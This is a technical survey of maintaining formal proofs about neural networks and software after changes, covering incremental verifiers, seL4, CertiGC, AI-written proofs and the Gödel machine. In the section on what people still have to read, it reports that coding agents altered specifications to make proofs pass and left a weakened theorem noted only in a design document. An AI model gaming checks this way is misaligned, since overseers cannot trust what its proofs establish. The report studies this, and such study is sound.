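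The tools did best on single layers with 2 to 10 inputs, where they solved 42% of the problems on average. On the two sets of networks taken from the neural network competition, with up to 512 units each, they solved 3% of the problems in one set and none in the other. By comparison, α,β-CROWN verified a network with 138 million parameters, but only as an idealised model.

Progress has also been uneven. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of ESBMC, the number of wrong answers fell from ten to zero, but the number of problems solved fell from 231 to 114.

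A successful proof of this kind covers only one program. It also depends on which mathematical library the program uses, because C leaves the exact results of functions such as the exponential to the library. CBMC and Pinaka gave far fewer wrong answers when Manino and colleagues supplied the verifiers with the code of one library. Several other verifiers solved fewer problems, probably because they had more code to analyse.

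The translation into C also revealed the gap in the opposite direction. Competition tools had found counterexamples to 208 properties of the idealised networks. For two of these properties, none of the counterexamples worked on the C program.

### Fixed-point arithmetic

Engineers can also avoid floating-point numbers by using fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole-number multiple of a fixed unit, such as 1/256. Sums are exact as long as they stay within the permitted range, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

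Jia and Rinard describe a related scheme that can use floating-point hardware. Suppose that all weights and values passed between layers are multiples of 0.01. Every product is then a multiple of 0.0001, and so is every sum of products. If the hardware's error is guaranteed to be less than 0.00005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.0001 recovers the exact result, so the network and the verifier agree exactly. For example, a computed value of 0.374203 rounds to the exact result, 0.3742.

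Fixed-point networks can be fast because numbers with fewer bits save time, memory and power. However, engineers have to convert the network, usually to 8-bit numbers, and check that it remains accurate. Conversion also changes the function the network computes, so a proof about the original does not apply to the converted network, which has to be verified separately.

Verifiers built for real numbers, such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou, do not directly apply to these networks, so researchers use solvers for integers or individual bits instead. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) gives one reason why fixed-point numbers are easier to analyse bit by bit. In fixed-point addition, each digit of the result depends only on the two digits in the same position and a carry. Floating-point numbers must first be aligned, so distant digits can interact.

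### When a proof lapses though no weight has changed

Each solution makes a proof depend on different features of the environment, which determine how much maintenance the proof needs. A new chip, a new library version or a larger batch can void a proof that assumes a particular order of addition. On the computer that Szász and colleagues used, processing ten images at a time instead of one reduced one network's accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. An operator might make that change to serve more users. If the software selects its own algorithms, the order of addition can change without anyone deciding to change it.

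Murray's certificates remain valid when only the order of addition changes, but not when the network moves to half precision or a different convolution algorithm. A proof about C code must be checked again when the math library changes. Fixed-point proofs are the most durable, because every correct implementation of the same format gives the same results.

Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Engineers who store this information with the proof can tell whether a hardware or software update affects the proof. Without this information, they would have to verify the network again after every update.

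## Verifying a network again after retraining

Unlike a hardware change, retraining alters the weights themselves. Every step of a proof uses the weights, so the old proof does not cover the new network, but part of the old work is still useful. In the earlier example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a split at x = 0 was enough to prove that y is at most 1.5. If retraining multiplies the first unit's output by 1.2, the same split shows that y is at most 1.2, so the property still holds. If the factor is 1.6, the split shows that y reaches 1.6 at x = 1, so the property fails.

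In both cases, a verifier that has stored the split only needs to redo the arithmetic. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a verifier built on this idea.

### How IVAN reuses a proof

IVAN extends any verifier that uses branch and bound. It stores the first proof as a tree of splits, whose leaves are the cases where the bounds were tight enough to prove the property. The tree records which ReLUs the verifier split, but not the weights, so it can guide a proof about another network with the same architecture.

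In an example with four ReLUs, the first proof makes four splits and calculates bounds nine times: for the four cases that it had to split and for the five leaves. Verifying a slightly altered network from scratch takes nine calculations again. IVAN saves work in two ways:

- It starts at the leaves. The bounds for the larger cases were too weak last time and probably still are, so IVAN skips them. This leaves five calculations.
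- It removes splits that helped little, which leaves three calculations.

IVAN chooses which splits to remove by comparing the lower bounds before and after each split. Suppose the bound was −7 before a split, and −2 and −6.9 in the two new cases. The split's score is the smaller improvement, 0.1, which means one case was hardly easier than the original problem. If the score is below a set threshold, IVAN deletes the split and keeps only the branch whose bound changed less, here the one with −6.9. If the new network needs further splits, IVAN gives priority to ReLUs that scored well in the old proof.

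The leaves cover every input even after these deletions, and IVAN recalculates each leaf's bounds with the new weights. A badly chosen tree can therefore waste time but cannot lead to a false proof. IVAN is also complete, since it can keep splitting where the old tree is not enough.

### Speed-ups and slowdowns

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on the ACAS Xu networks and on the local robustness of five image classifiers. They rounded the weights to 16 or 8 bits. In a separate stress test, they changed every weight of the image classifiers at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table shows IVAN's speedup over the same verifier starting from scratch. A number below 1 means IVAN was slower.

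| Network | Units | 16 bits | 8 bits | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, basic | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
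| CIFAR-10, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Nearly all of the time saved comes from a few hard problems. For the fully connected digit classifier with 16-bit weights, 86 of the properties had small trees, and IVAN reduced their total time only from 19 to 18 seconds. Another 12 had larger trees, and their total fell from 160 to 23 seconds. The largest speed-up was 43-fold, from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds, after IVAN cut a tree of 345 cases to 28. On some easy problems IVAN was slightly slower, because storing and processing the tree takes time.

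IVAN saves less time when the network changes more. With random changes of 10%, it was slower than a fresh start on four of the five classifiers, because the old tree led it to make poor splits. Keeping the old tree's unhelpful splits can also slow IVAN down. When it reused the whole tree on the wider CIFAR-10 network with 8-bit weights, it ran at 0.75 times the speed of a fresh start.

These tests are only indirect evidence about retraining, because they used networks altered by rounding or random noise, not by further training. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% random change alters a network more than rounding, removing weights or fine-tuning (a short round of further training) usually does. If so, IVAN should also help after light fine-tuning.

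*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a later tool that changes the order in which the verifier checks the old leaves. Olive starts with the leaves most likely to contain a counterexample, which are those deepest in the tree and with the lowest bounds. One version always follows this order, while another also tries less likely leaves in case the old tree is misleading.

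In tests on 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks, Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when the altered network violated the property, and about as fast when the property held. One would expect this, because a proof has to cover all the leaves, whatever their order. Quick refutation is useful after an update because engineers learn early that they cannot release the new version.

However, the test conditions favoured reuse. Zhang and colleagues chose properties whose first proofs had produced large trees. They altered the networks by rounding weights or by setting 0.1% to 12% of them to zero. They did not round the CIFAR-10 networks because rounding could change their behaviour too much.

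### Conditions under which the old proof still applies

IVAN always recalculates the bounds for the whole problem. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, instead looked for quick checks that let engineers keep most of the old proof. They had self-driving cars in mind. When a car encounters something unfamiliar, its developers may fine-tune the network, enlarge the set of inputs the proof must cover, or both.

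Their main method stores the set of values that the first proof computed for each layer. The old proof shows that every input leads into the first set, that each layer maps its set into the next, and that the last set contains only safe outputs. After fine-tuning, a verifier checks whether the new layers still map values into the same sets. If so, the property holds for the new network. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run in parallel.

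If one layer fails, the verifier computes a larger set for it and continues through the following layers until the values fit inside one of the old sets again. In the worst case they never do, and the whole network needs a new proof.

When only the input set grows, the verifier can check the first two layers and reuse the old proof for the rest. In one example, two inputs that ranged from −1 to 1 may now go up to 1.1. The old proof relied on a unit in the second layer never exceeding 12. Interval bounds for the larger input set give 12.4, which is too high, but an exact calculation for these two layers gives a maximum of 6.2, so the old proof still applies. Exact methods may be too slow for the whole network but fast enough for two layers.

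Another check uses a Lipschitz constant, as Murray's certificates do. Suppose the old proof bounds the output between 1 and 8, and any value from −10 to 10 is safe. If every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one and the constant is 100, the output can move by at most 2. It therefore stays between −1 and 10, and the property holds for the larger set of inputs.

Cheng and Yan tested the layer-by-layer method on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a lane using a camera. They kept the weights of the convolutional layers fixed during fine-tuning and verified only the layers after those. For larger input sets, the new check took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original verification time. For four successive rounds of fine-tuning, it took 37.52%, 4.19%, 4.68% and 8.52%. These last four figures count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so they leave out the computing time used by the others.

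The properties still held after every change in this test. A failed check means only that the old proof is not enough to establish the property, which may still be true.

### How much change a safety margin can absorb

A proof often establishes more than the property requires, and this margin can cover later changes to the network. Suppose a verifier has proved that h(x), the number that must stay positive, is at least 0.30 for every input in the set. If retraining changes h(x) by at most 0.12 for every input in that set, h(x) is still at least 0.18, so the property holds without a new proof.

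A second update that changes h by up to 0.25 lowers the guaranteed minimum to −0.07. The property may still hold, since the two changes could partly cancel or affect different inputs, but engineers now have to verify the network again. The new proof may also give a larger margin than the running total.

This method requires a reliable limit on how much the update changes h across the whole input set. Ugare and colleagues point to ReluDiff, a tool that compares two versions of a network and bounds the difference between their outputs.

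They also derive a simple limit for updates to the last layer. Let m be the lowest bound on h in the old proof, and let η be the greatest possible length of the vector that enters the last layer. Let c be the length of the vector of coefficients that combines the outputs into h. The old tree still proves the property if the size of the weight change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most

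m / (c × η)

With m = 0.30, c = 1 and η = 10, the limit is 0.03. This allows a change of 0.03 in one weight, or of 0.003 in each of 100 weights. The formula does not cover changes to earlier layers.

### Setting limits before the update

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates before retraining how far each weight may move. It uses interval bounds, with ranges for the weights instead of the inputs. For example, if an input is 2 and its weight may lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The method looks for the widest ranges within which the network is certain to keep its performance on the old task.

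Later training can use any data and any algorithm. If a step takes a weight outside its range, the program moves the weight back to the nearest limit. When the network has learned several tasks, each task has its own set of ranges, and the weights must stay where all the sets overlap.

This guarantee is weaker than those discussed so far because it covers average accuracy on the old task rather than every input in a set. It is also estimated from a sample, so the method subtracts an allowance for sampling error. With 10,000 test examples and 99% confidence, the allowance is about 1.5 percentage points, so a certified accuracy of 90% on the sample would guarantee about 88.5% on the old task as a whole.

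Interval bounds become looser with every layer, which leaves the early layers of a deep network almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated all layers of a small digit classifier, but only the last layer of a larger image classifier. For tasks such as detecting hate speech, they trained a single layer on top of language models that stayed fixed. The method gave useful guarantees in these experiments, but they do not show that it works when every layer of a large model changes.

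Wide ranges are also of little use for weights that hardly affect the output, and the search tends to give those weights the most room. In one digit experiment, a network confined to such ranges reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used some data from the second task to choose which weights to leave free, but this requires some knowledge of what the network will have to learn next.

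*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same method to reinforcement learning. It computes a region of weights for which the system is certain to choose safe actions in specified states, and keeps all later training inside that region.

### When the property changes and the network does not

Engineers may also need to verify a new property of an unchanged network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses "conflicts", combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has ruled out.

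Suppose a verifier has shown that, for changes of up to 0.10 per pixel, no counterexample has unit 3 active and unit 7 inactive. This conflict also holds for changes of up to 0.05, because those inputs are a subset of the original ones, so the verifier can skip every case with that combination. It may not hold for changes of up to 0.20, since one of the added inputs could be such a counterexample. Conflicts therefore carry over only when the new problem is a narrower version of the old one. They don't carry over to a retrained network, because new weights could make a previously impossible combination possible.

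Elsaleh and colleagues added this technique to Marabou and tested it on three tasks:

- They searched for the largest change that leaves a digit's classification the same, by testing a series of distances. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.
- They verified properties of a network used to certify a spacecraft docking system. Whenever Marabou ran out of time, they split the input set and passed the conflicts on to both parts. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds over 491 problems.
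- They looked for small sets of pixels that are enough to determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 pictures produced conflicts that the verifier could reuse, and on these the average set shrank only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

The docking problems came from a procedure that retrains the network whenever the verifier finds a counterexample. Conflicts could help within each problem, but the verifier had to collect new ones after retraining.

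Ugare and colleagues describe an earlier method that reuses a proof about small changes to all pixels of a picture to speed up proofs about other disturbances of the same picture, such as a rotation or an altered patch. Another method transfers parts of a proof between similar networks, but it handles only a few kinds of property and works with incomplete verifiers.

### Small edits, full retraining and new architectures

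Verifying a network again is easier when the edit is small, because most ReLUs keep the same state on the same inputs and the bounds move only slightly. The verifier can probably prove again any case it proved with some margin, and it will probably still need to split the cases it split before. The task is still harder than for ordinary software, where an edit usually affects a small part of the program, because fine-tuning can change weights in every layer.

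Full retraining from a new random starting point removes this similarity. Exchanging two hidden units of a network, together with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, but a tree that splits on unit 1 now splits on the wrong unit. Retraining may also give each unit a different role, making the old tree little better than a random list of splits. IVAN would still give sound answers, but it would probably be slower than verifying from scratch, as it was for most classifiers after random changes of 10%. The stored layer sets would be unlikely to fit, and the new weights would almost certainly lie outside any ranges computed in advance.

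Most of these methods cannot be used if the new network has a different architecture. An old tree may refer to ReLUs that the new network lacks, and an old layer set may have the wrong number of values. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) defines incremental verification as reuse between networks with the same architecture and similar parameters.

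The property remains usable as long as the inputs and outputs keep their meaning. A tree that splits the input ranges instead of the ReLUs, as in the ACAS Xu test, might also remain usable because it does not refer to anything inside the network. Cheng and Yan propose reusing the old proof if it relied on a simplified network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. It is then enough to show that the simplified network's possible outputs also include all those of the new network. Their experiment did not test this, and neither the tree nor the simplified network would save as much work as reuse after a small edit.

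### Measuring maintainability

These studies suggest three measures of how easy a network's proofs are to maintain. The most direct is the time needed to verify the network again, relative to verification without reuse. The table gives the results above in this form. The figures for Cheng and Yan are relative to the time for the original network, and the others are relative to solving the same problem from scratch.

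| Change | Method | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Larger input set | Stored layer sets | 0.2–5% |
| Fine-tuning of the later layers | Stored layer sets | 4–38% |
| Rounding to 16 bits | IVAN | 11–53% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | IVAN | 32–80% |
| Random changes of 2% | IVAN | 51–78% |
| Random changes of 10% | IVAN | 95–175% |
| Narrower property | Learned conflicts | 52–74% |

A low percentage is of little use if the verifier is slow to begin with. For the image classifiers, IVAN's baseline solved linear programs on CPUs, while today's leading verifiers propagate bounds on GPUs. On ACAS Xu, such advances in verifiers cut some proofs from hours to seconds, a far larger saving than any from reuse. A fair test would therefore also include the time in seconds and a comparison with the best current verifier starting from scratch.

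A second measure is the share of proven properties that still hold after an update. Suppose engineers had proved 100 properties of the old network. For the new one, the verifier proves 90 of them, finds counterexamples to 6 and runs out of time on 4. The share is then between 90% and 94%. It depends on the training as well as the verifier, because retraining can make a property false.

There is little evidence on how often verified properties still hold after a network is changed. Ugare and colleagues report that, after the weights of the fully connected digit classifier were rounded to 16 bits, 85 of 100 properties held, 13 failed and 2 remained unresolved. They do not report how many of the 13 had held before the rounding.

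The third measure is how much a network can change while its proof still holds, given as a limit on the change in the output or as a range for each weight. It is the most useful measure for a system that learns while it operates, because a program can check almost instantly whether every weight is within its range. For a network that engineers retrain every week, the time a new proof takes matters more.

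## Keeping software proofs valid when the code changes

A trained network runs on ordinary software, such as an operating system, numerical libraries and the program that loads its weights. Engineers have maintained proofs about ordinary software for much longer than proofs about networks, so there is better evidence of how much effort this maintenance takes.

Many software proofs are written in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly called Coq) or Lean. A person states the theorem and writes a proof script, a series of commands that break the theorem into simpler goals, and the assistant checks every step. Network verifiers search for a proof automatically, whereas the user of a proof assistant does most of the search. This makes it possible to prove much richer properties, but someone has to repair the script when the code changes.

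### The size and cost of the seL4 proof

seL4 is a small operating system kernel, the part of an operating system that manages memory and keeps programs from interfering with one another. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives a figure of about 12 person-years and $350 per line of code, which comes to about $3 million. The lower figure probably leaves out general tools that the team built along the way. Other projects have lower ratios. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) counts 32,000 lines of proof for the 6,000 lines of CompCert, a verified C compiler.

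*Selene* (2024) explains that the seL4 proof has several layers, from an abstract description of what the kernel does down to the C code. A change in the kernel's behaviour can therefore affect every layer. Many of the proof scripts also list commands without the intermediate results, so it is hard to see from the text why a step no longer works.

*QED at Large* reports that, in the seL4 data, effort grows in proportion to the size of the proof, and the size of the proof grows with the square of the size of the property. A property twice as long therefore takes about four times the effort. If engineers can split a system into ten independent parts, each with a tenth of the specification, the total effort falls to 10 × (1/10)² = 1/10 of the original. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* uses this relationship to argue for building systems from small modules with simple interfaces.

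The work needed to update a proof depends on how many of its parts rely on what changed. The seL4 team added reply capabilities, which are permissions to answer a request from another program. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* reports that verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, or roughly 8% of the 12 person-years above.

Proving a new property can disrupt existing proofs as much as changing the code does. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes an attempt to prove that programs on seL4 cannot learn about one another from timing. The specification has to record which memory addresses each operation touches, so many operations that used to only read the system's state would also change it. The existing proofs were already well over a million lines long, and the researchers put the new reasoning in a separate model to avoid disrupting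 them.

### CertiGC: when an invariant becomes false

A garbage collector finds the objects in memory that a program can no longer reach and frees their space. CertiGC, a verified collector written in C, sorts objects into generations by age, because most objects are useful only briefly. To clear a young generation, it copies the objects still in use to an older one. It finds them by starting from the program's variables, called roots, and following pointers from each object it copies. To save time, it does not search the older generations.

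This is safe only if no older object points to a younger one. The first version of the proof used this condition as an invariant, a statement that remains true throughout the run. The invariant always held because programs at the time could not change an object after creating it, and a new object can only point to objects that already exist.

The developers then wanted to let programs change existing objects. Suppose a program changes field k of x, an object in generation 2, so that it points to y, an object in generation 0. If nothing else points to y, the collector misses it and frees its space, leaving x pointing to memory that the program may reuse for something else. To prevent this, a short piece of code called a write barrier records the location (x, k) in a list called generation 0's remembered set. The collector treats every location on the list as an extra root.

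This fixed the program but not the proof, because the old invariant was now false. The new one is:

for every pointer from a to b, if a is in an older generation than b, the remembered set of b's generation contains the pointer's location

The new invariant allows heaps (arrangements of objects in memory) that the old one excluded, so every step that had relied on the old one needed a new argument. For example, the collector empties a generation's remembered set after collecting that generation, and the proof must show that no remaining pointer needs those entries. This holds because the surviving objects have moved to an older generation. The main theorem still concludes that a collection preserves the connections among objects reachable from the roots.

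### How Codex helped repair the proof

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped with this repair. Human developers started the work in November 2024 and had verified the function that processes remembered sets before Codex joined on 22 April 2026. Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April, and the developers merged the finished proof on 3 May.

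Codex proposed the new invariant and wrote the first formal version, and Wang decided it was the right one. Codex could add or change lemmas (intermediate results) freely, but it had to discuss any change to a definition. It could add a precondition to a specification only with evidence that the program needed it. Without these rules, the easiest repair would have been to assume more about the heap, which would have weakened the theorem.

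Two days after Rocq accepted the theorem, an audit found that the specification of the C program still required the old invariant. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed nothing about the C code on heaps with pointers from older to younger objects, which were the reason for the change. The requirement was left over from the original proof, not introduced by Codex. Rocq could not flag it because a theorem with an unnecessary precondition is still true.

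Codex was active for 59.3 hours and made 13,305 tool calls, including 5,337 to read files, 2,131 to check proofs and 1,731 to edit files. Wang's side wrote 415 prompts, about one for every nine minutes of Codex's active time, so an expert was supervising closely. About a fifth of the prompts came in the last three days, which were spent on the audit, cleanup and merging.

During the 12 days with Codex, the project gained 13,340 lines, compared with 5,316 in the previous 16 months. This is weak evidence of a speed-up, because the later work built on the earlier design and Wang does not report how many hours people worked in either period.

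### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann (*Prediction*, 2025) argued that writing proofs is an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Results from 2026 support this. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project between Anthropic and the company Theorem (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith (*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

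The libraries already had fuzz tests, which the team converted into specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a proof that, in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, the program exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion for any input under 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. It also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

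Reusing the tests saved people from writing specifications but also limited what the proofs establish. A decompression library that returned the wrong data without crashing would still satisfy the property they prove. For one program, the Linux kernel's version of zlib, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard for the data format.

Four other 2026 projects measured how well agents write individual proofs:

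- Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. Their system, Aria, had Claude Code write new ones. After each failure, it returned the error and the unproved goal, and allowed up to 30 retries.
- Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN*, built an agent that receives more detailed feedback. It sees the goals and assumptions just before the step that failed. The system also skips a failed branch temporarily, so that the agent can see errors in later branches at the same time.
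- Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCoder*, let an agent return to any earlier point in a proof and revise it from there.
- Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *VerusWeave*, removed parts of the proofs from concurrent programs written in Rust and asked four coding agents to restore them. In some tasks they removed one part, and in others every selected part of a module.

| Test | Solved | Time or cost |
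|---|---|---|
| Aria, 4,257 lemmas | 100% | 5.4 minutes of model time per lemma |
| RAIN with DeepSeek, 100 theorems | 91% in one run | $0.014 per theorem |
| RAIN with GPT-5.4, same theorems | 93% of attempts | $0.515 per theorem |
| ProofCoder, 280 hard lemmas | 60% (previous best system: 47%) | about half the cost of the previous best |
| VerusWeave, 75 single repairs | 75–85% | limit of 20 minutes |
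| VerusWeave, 17 whole modules | 29–47% | limit of 20 minutes |

RAIN's costs are averages over the theorems that both it and a general-purpose agent solved, and most of its theorems have short proofs, with 89 of the 100 needing at most 30 steps. The VerusWeave results suggest that making several connected repairs together is harder than making the same repairs separately, although the short time limit probably also lowered the success rate on whole modules.

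In all these tests, the agent received the correct statement and only had to find a proof. After a real change to a program, someone first has to decide which statements should change, and this was the difficult part of repairing CertiGC.

The way an agent writes a proof also affects how easy it is to maintain. Kan and colleagues found that Claude's first drafts tended to be brittle. One draft used a separate command for each of many easy cases, so adding or reordering a case could break it. A second agent therefore rewrote each accepted proof. In this example, it replaced the separate commands with one that handles all the easy cases.

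### The cost of 26 kernel updates

The best evidence on maintenance by AI comes from xv6, a small teaching operating system. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how two researchers used Claude Code to verify the xv6 kernel in 102 days, for less than $3,000 in subscriptions. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof development has about 1.6 million.

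They verified the compiled program, so even a small edit to the source can move instructions and addresses throughout the kernel and break proofs about functions that nobody edited. They updated the kernel 26 times and have timings for 25 of them. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the edit added a check to the source, which changed a specification as well as the addresses. Together, the 25 updates took 39.5 hours, or 1.8% of the agents' total time.

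Agents can now make such mechanical repairs with little effort. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would have been willing to fix all the proofs after every recompilation. They chose detailed, specialised proofs over more flexible ones because the computer checks them faster. Agents can repair these brittle proofs when they break, but people who later had to do so by hand would probably regret the choice.

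The updates were mostly small and were made while the researchers were actively working on the proof, so the results do not show that all maintenance takes little effort. Adding reply capabilities to seL4 took a person-year, but it was a much larger change, so that figure cannot be compared directly with the 12.2 hours. Changes to the environment also took more effort. The researchers updated their model of the RISC-V processor three times, and one update took significant effort because it brought in other changes to the model.

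### What people still have to read

Suppose a theorem states that a program sorts every list correctly, and an agent cannot repair the proof after the program changes. The agent could add the precondition "if the list has at most one element". The proof would then be easy and the checker would accept it, but the theorem would be almost worthless.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich saw agents do similar things. Early in the project, each function's specification and proof were in the same file, and agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier. The researchers then put specifications in separate files to make clear which files agents should not change.

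The researchers found a more serious problem near the end of the project, when they asked whether all the work was finished. Their theorem that the file system survives a power failure assumed that the computer restarts with a fresh copy of the original disk, instead of the disk as it was when the power failed, so it gave no useful guarantee about recovery. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers had not read the whole document.

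Software can detect some of these problems. RAIN and VerusWeave reject a proof if the agent has changed the theorem, skipped a step or added an axiom. But comparing the old and new theorems works only if the theorem is supposed to stay the same. If engineers add a feature, the specification usually has to change, and a person must judge whether the new version describes what the engineers intend. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification company, therefore argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck.

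Reviewers can have a lot to read. The main xv6 theorem describes what may appear on the console after a user types certain commands. Its meaning depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, which is 70% of the length of the kernel itself, and on another 21,212 lines in the standard RISC-V model. Nobody has to read the proofs, or the 85,000 lines of specifications for individual functions, because Rocq checks that they establish the main theorem. After a typical update, reviewers need to read only the changed definitions. But they also need to check that each precondition still makes sense for the new program, even if its text is the same, as the leftover condition in CertiGC shows.

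Reviewers also need to know which parts of a program the proof does not cover. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a compression program that ten agents wrote and proved in Lean. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that the program's own code had no memory errors in 105 million test runs, but that testing found two bugs in parts the proofs did not cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code the program depends on.

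### Which measures apply to learned weights

The time needed to repair a proof, relative to the time needed for the first one, means much the same for a program and a network. Another measure is the share of the old proof that survives, but the same share may save less work for a network. In software, the proof of an unaffected function can stay unchanged, whereas IVAN, which reuses a network's old proof tree, has to recalculate every bound with the new weights.

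Proof size is a poor measure of the human work of verifying a network, because the verifier produces the proof automatically. AI is making it a poor measure for software too. The xv6 development has about 240 lines per line of code, ten times the ratio for seL4, yet two people completed it in 102 days. Size still affects checking time, which is 81 minutes for xv6 on a 24-core machine.

Networks can also be judged by how much specification people must review after a change. They have an advantage here because retraining usually leaves the property unchanged, so there may be nothing new to review. But properties such as local robustness cover much less of what users want than a kernel's specification does.

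The seL4 rule that proof size grows with the square of the property's size does not apply to neural networks. A one-line property of a network can take hours to prove, because proving time depends largely on how many ReLUs the verifier has to split. Networks are also harder to divide into modules than conventional software. When engineers change a software function but not its specification, they usually need to repair only that function's proof. A network's units have no separate specifications, so engineers cannot limit a proof repair to one unit.

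The remedies for a failed proof differ too. The CertiGC developers understood how the collector works, so they could work out why the old invariant had failed and replace it. If retraining makes a network violate a property, engineers usually have to train it further, which changes the weights again and may invalidate the proofs of its other properties.

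## The Gödel machine and proofs about one's own successor

In the cases so far, people or their tools changed a system and then looked for a new proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a purely theoretical design for a program that reverses this order. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

### How the machine works

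The machine runs for a lifetime of T time steps. It receives inputs, some of which count as rewards, and produces outputs. Its utility at any moment is typically the expected total reward from then until T. Its initial software consists of an ordinary program for acting in the environment, which need not be very good, and a proof searcher.

Every proof starts from axioms stored in the machine. Besides the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, they describe:

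- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the environment, as far as anyone knows how it responds to the machine's outputs
- the utility function, including the value of each reward and the cost of each computation
- the initial code, including the proof searcher (this is not circular, since a program can contain a full description of itself).

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems, or recording what is in the machine's memory, so they cannot insert an invalid step. They can also propose new code. The search succeeds when a proof ends with a theorem of this form:

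u(switch to the new code at time t₁) > u(keep the current code at time t₁)

The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. At t₁ the machine switches to the new code, which may overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It can even replace the utility function, but only if the replacement is an improvement according to the old function.

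If the machine keeps its current code, it also continues searching for rewrites. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but further searching would find one that raises it to 130. Keeping the current code is then worth about 130, so the theorem is false for the first rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now is better than waiting for the searcher to find another.

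### The design judged by the four criteria

Schmidhuber's proof of soundness assumes that the axioms are consistent, which is not quite enough because consistent axioms can still be false. If one axiom is that pressing a certain lever always brings a reward, but the lever is broken, the machine may prove that it should spend more time pressing the lever. Once it records that no reward arrived, its observations contradict its axioms, and from a contradiction it can prove that any rewrite is good. Schmidhuber suggests a probabilistic version that avoids some of these contradictions, since a prediction with only 99% certainty can fail without contradicting anything.

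The machine is also incomplete, because a useful rewrite may have no proof that the searcher can find. There are several possible reasons:

- Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind leaves some true statements about arithmetic unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves any rewrite useful.
- The axioms may contain too little information about the environment. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on how its language model was trained, and no known axioms settle which.
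- A proof may exist but be too long to find in the machine's lifetime.

Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers often improve systems by experiment, without proof. The reply is more convincing for simple decisions. If an agent has no food at 8 pm and the shops close at 8:30, it may be easy to prove that leaving now is better than first planning the perfect route.

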